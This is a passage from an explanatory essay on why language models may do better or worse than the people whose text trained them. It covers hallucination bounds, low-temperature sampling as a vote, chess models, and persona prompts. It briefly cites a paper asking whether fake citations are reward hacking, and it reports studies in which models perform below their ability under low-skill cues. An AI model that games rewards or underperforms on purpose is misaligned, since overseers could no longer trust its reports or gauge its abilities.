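Exposure bias lowers the average only when the fit is imperfect. Such a model might make a mistake that no writer would have made at that point, then continue as a careless writer would. Or it might reach a context that never occurs in the training text, where the loss does not constrain its predictions, as the previous section explained.

Models that reason in writing before answering did much better. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, earlier errors did not affect them, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. But *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found that wrong answers in a conversation can still sharply reduce performance. When the researchers inserted mistakes as either the model's earlier replies or the user's suggestions, the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 38 percent on math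 problems and 40 percent on coding problems. Repeating the mistake more often made things worse. Further training on conversations with inserted errors helped considerably. Because the researchers supplied the errors, the experiment measures how models react to mistakes, not how often they make them on their own.

### Inventing facts from error-free text

A model trained on wrong answers will reproduce some of them, as it does with 398. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce falsehoods, or "hallucinate", even if every sentence in its training text were true.

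Their main example is birthdays. Suppose the training text contains 1,000 correct statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items that appear only once in a sample to estimate how much of the source the sample has missed. Here it implies that about 20 percent of further birthday statements from the source would be about people not yet covered. A model that matches the source therefore puts about 20 percent of its probability on birthday statements about such people. It has learned the form of these statements but can't work out the dates, so it will get them wrong about 364 times in 365. Roughly a fifth of its birthday statements will be false, even though all the ones it was trained on were correct.

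Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of this result. The 2025 paper extends it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". It also derives it from a more general link between writing true statements and recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are drawn evenly from all plausible false ones. To use a language model as the judge, accept a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible false statements. If V is the number of valid statements, then

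rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudgment − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted statements.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of misjudgment. Each false statement that the judge accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice as much. The judge may also reject true statements. If δ is small, the model gives the rejected statements about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The true ones among them have a total probability of at most V/E, because each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest falls on false statements. For birthdays that the model has never seen, the judge does no better than chance, so it misjudges about half the items, and nearly all the model's output is false.

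Cross-entropy loss tends to keep δ small, because if the accepted statements had too much or too little total probability, scaling it down or up would reduce the loss. So a base model that avoided these errors would have to depart from its training objective.

This doesn't contradict Proposition 1. If the writers never make mistakes, their average score is perfect, and a perfectly fitted model would match it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would produce no falsehoods. Real training text is limited, so the model's birthday statements are less accurate than those of every writer it learned from.

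*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the prediction on simple models trained on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of one-off facts rose from 0 to 100 percent, the rate of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. The theory allows the rate of false statements to stay below the share of one-off facts here because the models also became less well calibrated. Miao and Kearns then repeated as little as 5 percent of the training examples to deliberately make models less calibrated, so that they matched the data less closely. This cut false statements by up to 40 percent with no loss of accuracy.

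One-off facts do not explain everything that models make up. Books and articles usually get many mentions online, yet models have often made up references to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor fit could be the cause. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that they name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes of hallucination but do not separate the two experimentally.

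The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every system. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. A program that used a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else, would never invent a fact, though it would predict text very poorly.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reply that giving up calibration is not enough by itself. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that makes any statements beyond its training text will very probably make false ones, and more data alone does not fix this. Repeating examples could still help by shifting probability toward statements the model has already seen. But the framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for arithmetic. *Tracing the Scientific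 Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of 2.345754 < 8.754, which a model can get right from the structure of numbers without having seen it. Similarly, a model that has learned to multiply can answer 17 × 24 with 408 even if nobody ever wrote the answer down.

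## How low temperature turns many writers into a majority vote

At temperature 1, a model that perfectly imitates the careful and careless writers gets 17 × 24 right 40 percent of the time. The same model gets it right every time if the software always takes the most probable answer. This needs no further training and can make a model more accurate than every writer in its data, but only if the right answer is usually the most common one.

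### Sharpening the probabilities

To apply a temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again:

new probability of x = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so the software squares the four probabilities for 17 × 24. The squares are 0.16, 0.0625, 0.04 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.285. The new probability of 408 is 0.16/0.285, or 56 percent.

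| Temperature | 408 (correct) | 398 | 418 | 428 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 25% | 23% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 22% | 14% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 81% | 12% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature changes the ratios between the answers' probabilities but not their order. At temperature 1, 408 is 1.6 times as probable as 398. At 0.5 the ratio is 1.6², or 2.56, and at 0.1 it is 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. At a low enough temperature, even a tiny lead makes the most probable answer almost certain.

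A model computes a score called a logit for each token, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formula, which divides every logit by the temperature T before taking exponentials. This makes the new probabilities proportional to the original ones raised to the power 1/T.

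Zhang and colleagues define temperature slightly differently in their proofs. They divide the probabilities themselves by T, take exponentials and rescale. For 17 × 24, this would give 408 only 29 percent at T = 1 and 69 percent at T = 0.1, so their temperatures don't match the usual ones. But as T approaches zero, both definitions put all the probability on the most common answer. The proofs about low temperature depend only on that limit, so they also hold for the usual definition.

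### When the vote beats the best writer

Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the writers. Strictly speaking, it is a plurality vote, since 408 wins with 40 percent. According to their Proposition 2, sampling at all sufficiently low temperatures beats the best writer in the data if and only if greedy decoding does.

The model's average score is a sum of scores weighted by probabilities. As the temperature falls toward zero, these probabilities approach those of greedy decoding, so the average score approaches greedy decoding's score. If greedy decoding scores higher than the best writer, the model must also score higher at every temperature below some threshold. Conversely, if the model scores higher than the best writer at every temperature below some threshold, including zero, then greedy decoding does too, because it is the model at temperature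 zero.

The careful writer answers 17 × 24 correctly 60 percent of the time, while greedy decoding is correct 100 percent of the time. The model is more accurate than the careful writer at temperatures below about 0.44.

The proposition concerns the average over a whole test, though. If answers are either right or wrong and there are no ties, greedy decoding scores 1 on every question where the right answer is the most common and 0 on the others. To beat a writer who gets 60 percent of the test right, the right answer must be the most common on more than 60 percent of the questions.

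Proposition 3 shows that one writer can be enough. Suppose someone picks among four answers at random 80 percent of the time and otherwise gives the right one. The random picks land on each answer 20 percent of the time, so the writer gives the right answer 40 percent of the time in total and each wrong answer only 20 percent. Greedy decoding is therefore always right. The same holds for any share of random picks below 100 percent, but not for someone who always forgets to carry, because a model of that person will make the same mistake.

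Proposition 4 applies to specialists. Suppose ten writers each know a different subject perfectly and guess evenly among four answers on the other nine. On any question, one writer knows the answer and nine guess, so the right answer gets 32.5 percent of the mixture and each wrong answer gets 22.5 percent. On a test that covers all ten subjects equally, every writer scores 32.5 percent and greedy decoding scores 100 percent. Greedy decoding also outscores every writer on any test that covers at least two of the subjects. This example assumes that the specialists write equally often about every subject. Real specialists write more about what they know, which can help a model even at temperature 1, as the next section explains.

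A majority vote can also correct writers who each favor a particular mistake, as long as their mistakes differ. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two writers. Suppose both write the correct answer, 408, 40 percent of the time, but one otherwise writes 398 and the other 418. Each writer's most common answer is wrong, but in an equal mixture of the two, 408 has 40 percent and each mistake has only 30, so the vote picks 408.

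### Chess models trained on weak players

Chess is a convenient test because ratings measure a player's skill on a single scale. On the chess site Lichess, the mean rating was 1525, with 5 percent of players below 1000 and 10 percent above 2000 (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*).

Maia is a set of nine chess models, each trained on games between players in one narrow rating range, from 1100 up to 1900. It is meant to predict what a person would play, so it chooses moves without searching ahead. Each version nevertheless plays better than the players it learned from. The 1100 version, trained on players rated 1100 to 1200, reached a rating of about 1500, and Zhang and colleagues call this result the main inspiration for their work. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare that version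 to a committee of 1100-rated players whose mistakes tend to cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models, capped at ratings of 1000, 1300 and 1500, and named them ChessFormers. They are separate from Maia's current successor, which uses an architecture also called *Chessformer* (2026). Each ChessFormer has 50 million parameters and was trained on Lichess games played in 2023. The models processed each game as a string of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character. Their training data included the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

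To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 100 games against each of three settings of the chess program Stockfish. They had first used games against Maia to rate these settings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 on the Lichess scale. A model that failed five times to produce a legal move lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, which is almost greedy decoding, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Elsewhere the paper puts the 1000 model at about 1450. Even the lower figure is about 450 points above anyone in that model's training data, an advantage that should win about 93 percent of the points under the standard Elo formula. A model trained on roughly the weakest twentieth of Lichess players played about as well as the average Lichess player. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

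Zhang and colleagues compare the low-temperature model to a beginner who sits in an auditorium full of 1000-rated players and plays whichever move they shout loudest. Most of these players will overlook something during a game, but usually not the same thing at the same moment.

The move-by-move results support this explanation. The researchers took 100 games that the 1000 model played at temperature 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish settings. At each turn, they compared the model's move with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1, using Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning. Low temperature raised that chance by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.80 to 39.95 percent. The gain was concentrated in a few positions, some of which gained more than 5 points. Weak players often play reasonably until one serious blunder, so avoiding a few blunders can greatly improve their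 results. Even at low temperature, the model matched Stockfish's first choice only 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent at temperature 1.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed to improve on its players because its training games were not varied enough. In their view, a player rated 1000 is roughly a noisy version of one rated 1500, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found that in positions that came up more than 100 times in a million games, players' moves varied most in the games capped at 1000, less at 1300 and least at 1500.

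That fits their explanation but is not strong evidence for it. Better players make fewer mistakes, so their moves will usually vary less whether or not variety is what limits the model. The measure also leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. All three models ended up near 1500, so perhaps a model of this size, playing without a board, can't get much further. Training a larger model on the same games would help separate these explanations.

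### Facts and reading questions

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls this effect skill denoising. To test it, the researchers invented a large collection of facts about fictional people, places and other things, then simulated writers who each got a random 20 percent of them right and believed something false but similar in kind, such as the wrong country, for the rest. They trained GPT-2 on ten million paragraphs by these writers. With 100 writers, the model completed more than 80 percent of the facts correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20 percent.

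The right answer can win the vote easily even though only about 20 of the 100 writers give it on any question. If the other 80 spread their answers over 50 plausible mistakes, each mistake gets fewer than two votes on average. With only a handful of writers, a mistake can tie with the right answer or beat it by chance. The mistakes in the experiment were independent by design, so the result confirms that a trained model can carry out this kind of vote, but not that real people's mistakes are independent.

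Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures gave more accurate answers, but the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it does not show whether the models outperformed them. Some of the gain may also have come from something other than voting. A model that fits its data imperfectly gives some probability to tokens that no writer would have used, and a low temperature removes the model's own errors along with the writers'.

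The researchers claim only that low temperature removes errors. They say their results are no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### How far the ox comparison goes

The post about Galton's ox, *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input*, takes the term "noise" from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who uses it to mean unwanted variation between judgments that should agree, as when employees of one insurance company quote different prices for the same policy. The post treats the fairgoers' errors as pure noise, which averages out across a crowd of 787.

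Galton took the median guess, whereas a language model using greedy decoding, the zero-temperature limit, takes the most common one. That is sensible for a multiplication problem, where many people give exactly the same answer, but it may not be for the weight of an ox. People like round numbers, so the most common guess might be 1,250 pounds even if the median is 1,207. If most people instead guess to the nearest pound, so few will agree on any number that chance could determine which is most common.

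Cunningham argues that a model that always gives the same answer has a substantial advantage, because people's answers vary from person to person and from one occasion to the next. But consistency only helps if the answer is good, since a program that answered 398 to every question would also be perfectly consistent.

Removing variation can also be a mistake when there is no single right answer. In a comment, the post's author recalls a venture capital firm that refused to invest in any company that all its partners liked. Similarly, in fiction, if 55 percent of writers let the captain drown and 45 percent let the captain return, the captain drowns in every story under greedy decoding. A reader who sees many of these stories could reasonably call the model unoriginal, which is close to Chiang's complaint, although the model is choosing the most common option rather than blending the options.

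### When most people make the same mistake

Suppose on another question 30 percent of writers are right, 50 percent share one mistake and 20 percent make a different one. At temperature 1, a faithful model is right 30 percent of the time. At 0.5 this falls to 24 percent, and under greedy decoding the model is always wrong. Adding more writers with the same habits doesn't help, because it would only make it more certain that the shared mistake is the most common answer.

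Whether low temperature helps therefore depends on the mix of questions. On a test that combines questions like this one with questions like 17 × 24, the model scores between 30 and 40 percent at temperature 1. Greedy decoding gets all the questions like 17 × 24 right and all the others wrong, so it scores higher if questions like 17 × 24 make up more than a third of the test.

Chess players share habits too. When someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen undefended, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. They also show a position where a pawn move is tempting but wrong, and Maia predicts that players stop making it only at a rating of around 1500. A model that imitates weaker players will probably make the same move at any temperature.

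The best-known evidence for language models comes from *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). *TruthfulQA* contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The models answered by greedy decoding, and people judged the answers. GPT-3 answered at most 58 percent of the questions truthfully, compared with 94 percent for a human participant with internet access.

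Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version said that the mirror would shatter. We would expect this if the larger models had learned more accurately what people write. The researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 answered correctly, which could have skewed its results, but GPT-Neo and GPT-J showed a similar trend and were not used to choose the questions. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Shared misconceptions therefore seem to explain much of the result.

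The trend toward worse answers has not lasted. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* reported in 2025 that stronger models now tended to score higher, even among base models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, was probably close to human accuracy. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training accounts for a good part of the improvement. Base models may have improved because better predictors are better at distinguishing a passage that repeats a myth from one that corrects it. The questions, which have been public since 2021, may also have entered the training text.

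TruthfulQA is no longer a reliable measure, at least in its multiple-choice forms. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that simple rules could score 79.6 percent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The benchmark's creators replaced it with a version that offers one true and one false answer, but *Judging by the cover*, from September 2026, found clues there too. In that version, 25 percent of the true answers begin with a negation such as "No", compared with 6 percent of the false ones. A basic classifier that used six such features and never saw a question was right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers released a cleaned set of 476 pairs. These flaws do not undermine the main 2021 result, because those models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

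### Why the likeliest words can make poor text

So far each answer has been a single token. In a longer answer, greedy decoding amounts to a separate vote on each token, which can give a different result from a vote on whole answers.

Suppose 40 percent of writers answer "408", 30 percent answer "About 400", 20 percent answer "About 420" and 10 percent answer "About 390". Greedy decoding first picks "About", because 60 percent of writers begin with it, and then "400", the most common continuation. The result is "About 400", even though "408" was the more common answer and the correct one. The ChessFormers could have the same problem, because they choose characters rather than whole moves. If most players want to move a knight but disagree about where, the models can choose the letter N even when the most popular single move is a pawn move. Voting on complete answers avoids this, as a later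 section explains.

Searching for the most probable complete text would not solve the problem in general. There are far too many texts to check, and the most probable one is often bad. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that in machine translation it is often the empty string. Every added token lowers a text's probability, so an empty answer can be more probable than any particular long one.

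The most probable text can also be unlike anything people write, because people often choose words that are not the most predictable. Holtzman and colleagues suspect this is a basic property of language, because people try not to state the obvious.

"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" (2019) reports an experiment in which GPT-2 Large continued 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens each. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, 74 percent of the continuations ended in a phrase repeated over and over, compared with 0.28 percent of the human texts. Each repetition made the next one more probable, so the model was unlikely to escape a loop once it had entered one.

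Sampling at temperature 1 had the opposite problem. The text rarely repeated itself but drifted into nonsense. The model gave tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens a little probability each, and together they came up too often. Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which samples only from the most probable tokens that together make up a chosen share of the probability, such as 95 percent. This removes most of the nonsense without forcing the model to take the top token every time.

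Repetition became less severe as models and their training data improved, then returned in models that reason at length before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest. All of them sometimes got stuck repeating themselves at low temperature. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30 percent of its answers under greedy decoding, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4 percent. Since perfect imitation would have given both models the same rate, the researchers mainly blame errors in what the small model learned.

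One of their explanations shows how a vote can go wrong even when the source is usually right. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step in a proof 70 percent of the time and restates a known fact the other 30 percent. The smaller model has learned when a new step is due but not which of five possible steps is correct. To keep its loss low, it divides the 70 percent evenly among them, giving each 14 percent. Restating the fact still has 30 percent, so it wins the vote, whereas the correct step would win in the larger model. Greedy decoding from the smaller model therefore restates the fact and, because the next choice is much the same, restates it again.

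Raising the temperature gets the smaller model out of most loops, but its answers remain longer than the larger model's because it still assigns too little probability to the correct step. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap and look to better training for a real solution.

Lowering the temperature somewhat below 1 makes little difference to the accuracy of many current models. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, tested 29 open models already trained to follow instructions. On a set of programming problems, Qwen3.8-27B solved 61 to 64 percent at every temperature they tried up to 1, whichever method they used to discard unlikely tokens. In a separate writing test with ten models at temperature 1, typically no other token had even a tenth of the top token's probability at each step, so lowering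 the temperature would change little. Higher temperatures were much riskier. At temperature 2, coding agents that used top-p solved none of 100 software problems, while agents restricted to a few of the most probable tokens solved between 46 and 62.

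## How the context selects which writers are imitated

The careful and careless writers each supply half the answers to 17 × 24, so a faithful model at temperature 1 gets it right 40 percent of the time if the question appears with no surrounding text. In real text, something usually comes before the question, such as a textbook heading or a forum argument, and hints at who is writing. A model that uses this information predicts better, so training favors using it. The model then imitates some writers more than others, and the mix changes with the prompt.

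### Inferring the writer from the text

Suppose 17 × 24 comes at the end of a list of sums by one writer, like the list in the section on sampling. The careful writer is right three times as often as the careless one, so each right answer triples the odds in favor of the careful writer. After three right answers, the odds are 27 to 1, and a faithful model gets 17 × 24 right 59 percent of the time. After three wrong answers, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of the careless writer, and the model gets it right only 24 percent of the time. The model doesn't need labels for the two writers to do this, because it only has to learn that right answers tend to follow right answers.

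Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without authors' names, and trained a small network to predict them. Partway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, 89 percent of its output matched that type.

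Large models do something similar with ordinary prose, though less reliably. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect. The model could produce the right physics in both cases, but a wrong expectation fit the character in the second story.

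Chess allows a more precise test, because players have ratings. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a model to predict the next character in 16 million game records without showing it the ratings. From the model's internal state, a classifier could distinguish players below 1550 from players above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for an untrained network. Karvonen then computed the average difference between the model's internal states in strong and weak players' games, and added it to the model's state during play. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. In games from the normal starting position, the win rate rose only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. One explanation Karvonen offers is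 that random moves look like the work of weak players, so the model continues as a weak player would until something corrects it.

A model can therefore perform below its ability. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that takes the players' ratings as an input, on more than a million positions in which it blunders when given a low rating but finds the best move when given a high one. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state with about 96 percent accuracy, whatever the rating. Retraining only the output layer, which holds 8.2 percent of the model's parameters, raised the share of best moves on new positions from 14.4 to 82.8 percent at ratings below 1200. Maia-2 already chose the best move in 89.4 percent of these positions when given ratings of 1800 to 1999, so the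 retraining mostly recovered an ability that the low rating had suppressed.

### How specialists can lift the mixture above every writer

On 17 × 24 alone, context can at most identify the careful writer, which gives 60 percent accuracy at temperature 1. Over a range of subjects, there may be no single best writer, and then a model can outperform every writer overall.

Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60 percent. If each writes 90 percent of the text in their own field and the other writes the rest, a faithful model at temperature 1 is right 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 30 = 84 percent of the time in both fields.

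| | Law | Cryptography | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Cryptographer | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Model, if specialists write 90% of the text in their field | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Model, if each writes half the text in both fields | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model, if outsiders write 90% of the text in each field | 36% | 36% | 36% |

A model at temperature 1 cannot beat its best writer if the writers have equal shares of the text on every question. Here the shares depend on the subject, and the model beats both writers once each specialist writes more than half the text in their own field. It still falls short of the 90 percent that the right specialist would score on each question, so it meets Cunningham's strong standard but not the super-strong one.

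*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* calls this skill selection and proves a condition for it. For two writers a and b, let r(a, x) be a's average score on question x, and let g(a|x) be a's share of the text on that question. The paper's Theorem 2.1 says that the model can beat both writers only if

average over the test of [r(a, x) − r(b, x)] × [g(a|x) − g(b|x)] > 0

Each writer must tend to write more in the fields where they are better. For the lawyer and the cryptographer, the product of the two differences is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 in law. In cryptography both differences are negative, so the product is again 0.48.

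The proof starts from the model's score on a question, which is g(a|x) r(a, x) + g(b|x) r(b, x). Because the shares g(a|x) and g(b|x) add up to 1, the model's lead over writer a is the average of g(b|x) [r(b, x) − r(a, x)], and its lead over writer b is the average of g(a|x) [r(a, x) − r(b, x)]. The sum of the two leads is the expression in the theorem, so that expression is positive if the model beats both writers.

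The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the sum can be positive when one of the leads is negative. Suppose an expert is right 90 percent of the time in both fields, a novice is right 30 percent of the time in both, and the expert writes 90 percent of the text. The expression is again 0.48 and the model again scores 84 percent, which is 54 points above the novice but 6 points below the expert. A model can beat every writer only if different writers are better at different things.

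*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* also reports an experiment on skill selection, using its collection of invented facts. The researchers divided the facts into 5,000 clusters as fields of expertise. Each simulated writer knew 1 percent of the facts, or 10 percent in a second set of runs, and was more accurate in some clusters than in others. A setting called α controlled how closely writers kept to what they knew. At α = 1, the chance that a writer stated a fact equaled the writer's accuracy in that cluster. Lower values made writers state more of the facts they had wrong. The researchers trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs at values of α from 0.8 to 1. With enough writers, the model got nearly all the facts right at both levels of knowledge, and its accuracy rose steadily with α.

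Voting may explain some of the model's accuracy. Suppose that writers who know 1 percent of the facts know each cluster either perfectly or not at all. At α = 0.8 they still state a fifth of the facts they have wrong, so wrong versions of each fact appear about 20 times as often as the right one. A model sampled at temperature 1 would then be right about 5 percent of the time. Because the simulated mistakes were random, the right answer can still be more common than any single wrong one, and greedy decoding, which seems to be the paper's default, can then pick it. The experiment therefore does not show how well selection works when most non-specialists share a misconception.

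### Subjects where the least accurate write the most

Cunningham had already proposed specialization as one way imitation could beat people, since people tend to write about what they know. A model answers questions about fish like an ichthyologist. Cunningham expects the same of a medical model trained on scans labeled by different specialists, with a pediatric radiologist labeling the children's scans and a veterinary radiologist labeling the animals'. The model could outperform any one of those specialists.

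The same mechanism can also make a model less accurate. Cunningham suggests that the most talkative people may be the least accurate on conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience. A model that imitates the text on those subjects could do worse than an average person, like the model in the table that scores 36 percent. If all the wrong answers to each question were the same, greedy decoding would lower that score to zero.

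Cunningham's example is weaker than the argument it illustrates. When asked about the characteristics of Virgos in October 2023, GPT-4 answered as an astrologer would, with a matter-of-fact list of traits. But many people who ask that question want to know what astrologers think. A better test would be to ask whether birth dates predict personality, because an astrologer and a psychologist would disagree about the facts.

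How much specialization helps a real model depends on who writes about each subject. It probably helps in technical fields such as cryptography, because few people without training write about them at length. The benefit is less clear for health and diet, since many people write about them and only a small share are specialists. The wording of the prompt also matters. A question worded like one in a medical journal should lead the model to give more weight to doctors' writing than the same question worded like a forum post.

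### Prompts that imply a careless author

If a model infers the writer's skill from the prompt, a careless prompt should lead to careless answers. The best-known early test is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a version of GPT trained further on public code. The researchers put subtle bugs into the code in the prompt, such as single-character typos or loops that ran one step too far. Codex then wrote worse code than it did after correct examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped only slightly.

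*Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies models' tendency to continue buggy code with more bugs as unwanted imitation, since bugs in the training data are probably often followed by others. Larger models still wrote correct code more often than smaller ones, whether or not the prompt contained bugs. But bugs in the prompt reduced the larger models' accuracy more, as one would expect if better predictors are better at recognizing a careless programmer.

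Another explanation is that bugs confuse the model. The Codex researchers considered this unlikely to be a large factor, because public code contains plenty of similar mistakes. But confusion seems to matter in a harder task, where the bug is in the function the model has to finish. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found that such bugs cut the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 41–55 percent to 0.5–3 percent. The models often wrote nearly the same code as they did without the bug, which imitating a careless author would not explain. Both studies are too old to be a good guide to how well current models handle bugs.

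### Does asking for an expert help?

Many users try to steer a model toward better output by starting a prompt with "You are an expert in" some subject. Recent tests of these persona prompts have found small and inconsistent effects on accuracy.

*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert personas on nine open models trained to follow instructions, using 27 sets of questions. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the sets, and many of those results showed no significant difference. Llama-3.1-70B gained the most, improving on 37 percent of the sets when given experts in a moderately narrow field, such as ancient history. Gemma-2-27B with very narrow experts got worse on 22 percent of the sets, twice as many as improved. On average, accuracy rose about 0.8 percentage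 points with each step up in the persona's specialization and about 0.7 with each step up in education.

Irrelevant details sometimes had larger effects. Giving the model a name or a favorite color lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. This measure takes the worst result from twelve names or six colors, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical one, but the drop is still much larger than the usual benefit of an expert persona.

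Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 71.6 percent without a persona to 68.0 percent with a very short one and 66.3 percent with a long one. They suggest that the extra instructions interfere with recalling facts. Personas improved tone and format, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the share of harmful requests refused on one test from 53.2 to 70.9 percent. In models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, almost any persona raised overall scores, whether or not its expertise matched the question, which suggests that the gain came from the longer prompt rather than the choice of writer.

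The most favorable result comes from *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 20 models on seven benchmarks using prompts that combined an expert role with an instruction to think step by step. The role prompts beat the better of two plain prompts in about two thirds of cases. However, the comparison used the best role and wording for each model and benchmark, and picking the best of several prompts after seeing the scores will usually produce an improvement even if roles do nothing. The study also did not test whether individual differences were statistically significant.

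Their largest gain also looks like doubtful evidence of added skill. With a role, Gemma3-12B rose from 23.2 to 67.3 percent on a set of five-choice algebra problems, where guessing would score 20 percent. Models of similar size scored around 60 to 70 percent on the same problems without a role. Perhaps the role mainly changed the format of Gemma's output, so that the scoring software could find its answers. On a set of science questions, the same model fell from 85.4 to 51.4 percent.

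When Khan and colleagues replaced "expert" with "amateur", accuracy fell for all six models on all three benchmarks. Part of the drop may be because they had tuned the prompt with the word "expert" in it. Most other changes of wording also lowered the scores, though "amateur" generally lowered them the most. It seems to be easier to make an assistant perform below its ability than above it, probably because later training already pushes assistants toward good answers, so asking for an expert changes little compared with asking for an amateur. None of the models they tested were trained to reason at length before answering, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones.

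Personas have a clearer effect on how answers read. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared prompts on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles and found only small differences in overall quality. The roles made answers seem more expert and more structured, but harder to read and less direct. Another language model judged the answers, so these ratings are only a rough guide to what human readers would think. A model can easily imitate an expert's tone without the expert's accuracy, which could mislead users who judge by tone.

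### Labeling or removing weaker text

Developers can also change the training data. The Codex paper suggested either removing buggy code before training or labeling code by quality and then asking for the "high quality" label when the model is in use. A label makes the writer's skill explicit, so the model doesn't have to infer it from style. Labeling also keeps the weaker code in the training data, and the model may still learn useful things about programming from it.

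For 17 × 24, a faithful model at temperature 1 would be right this often:

| Context or training data | Share of answers imitated from the careful writer | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the writer | 50% | 40% |
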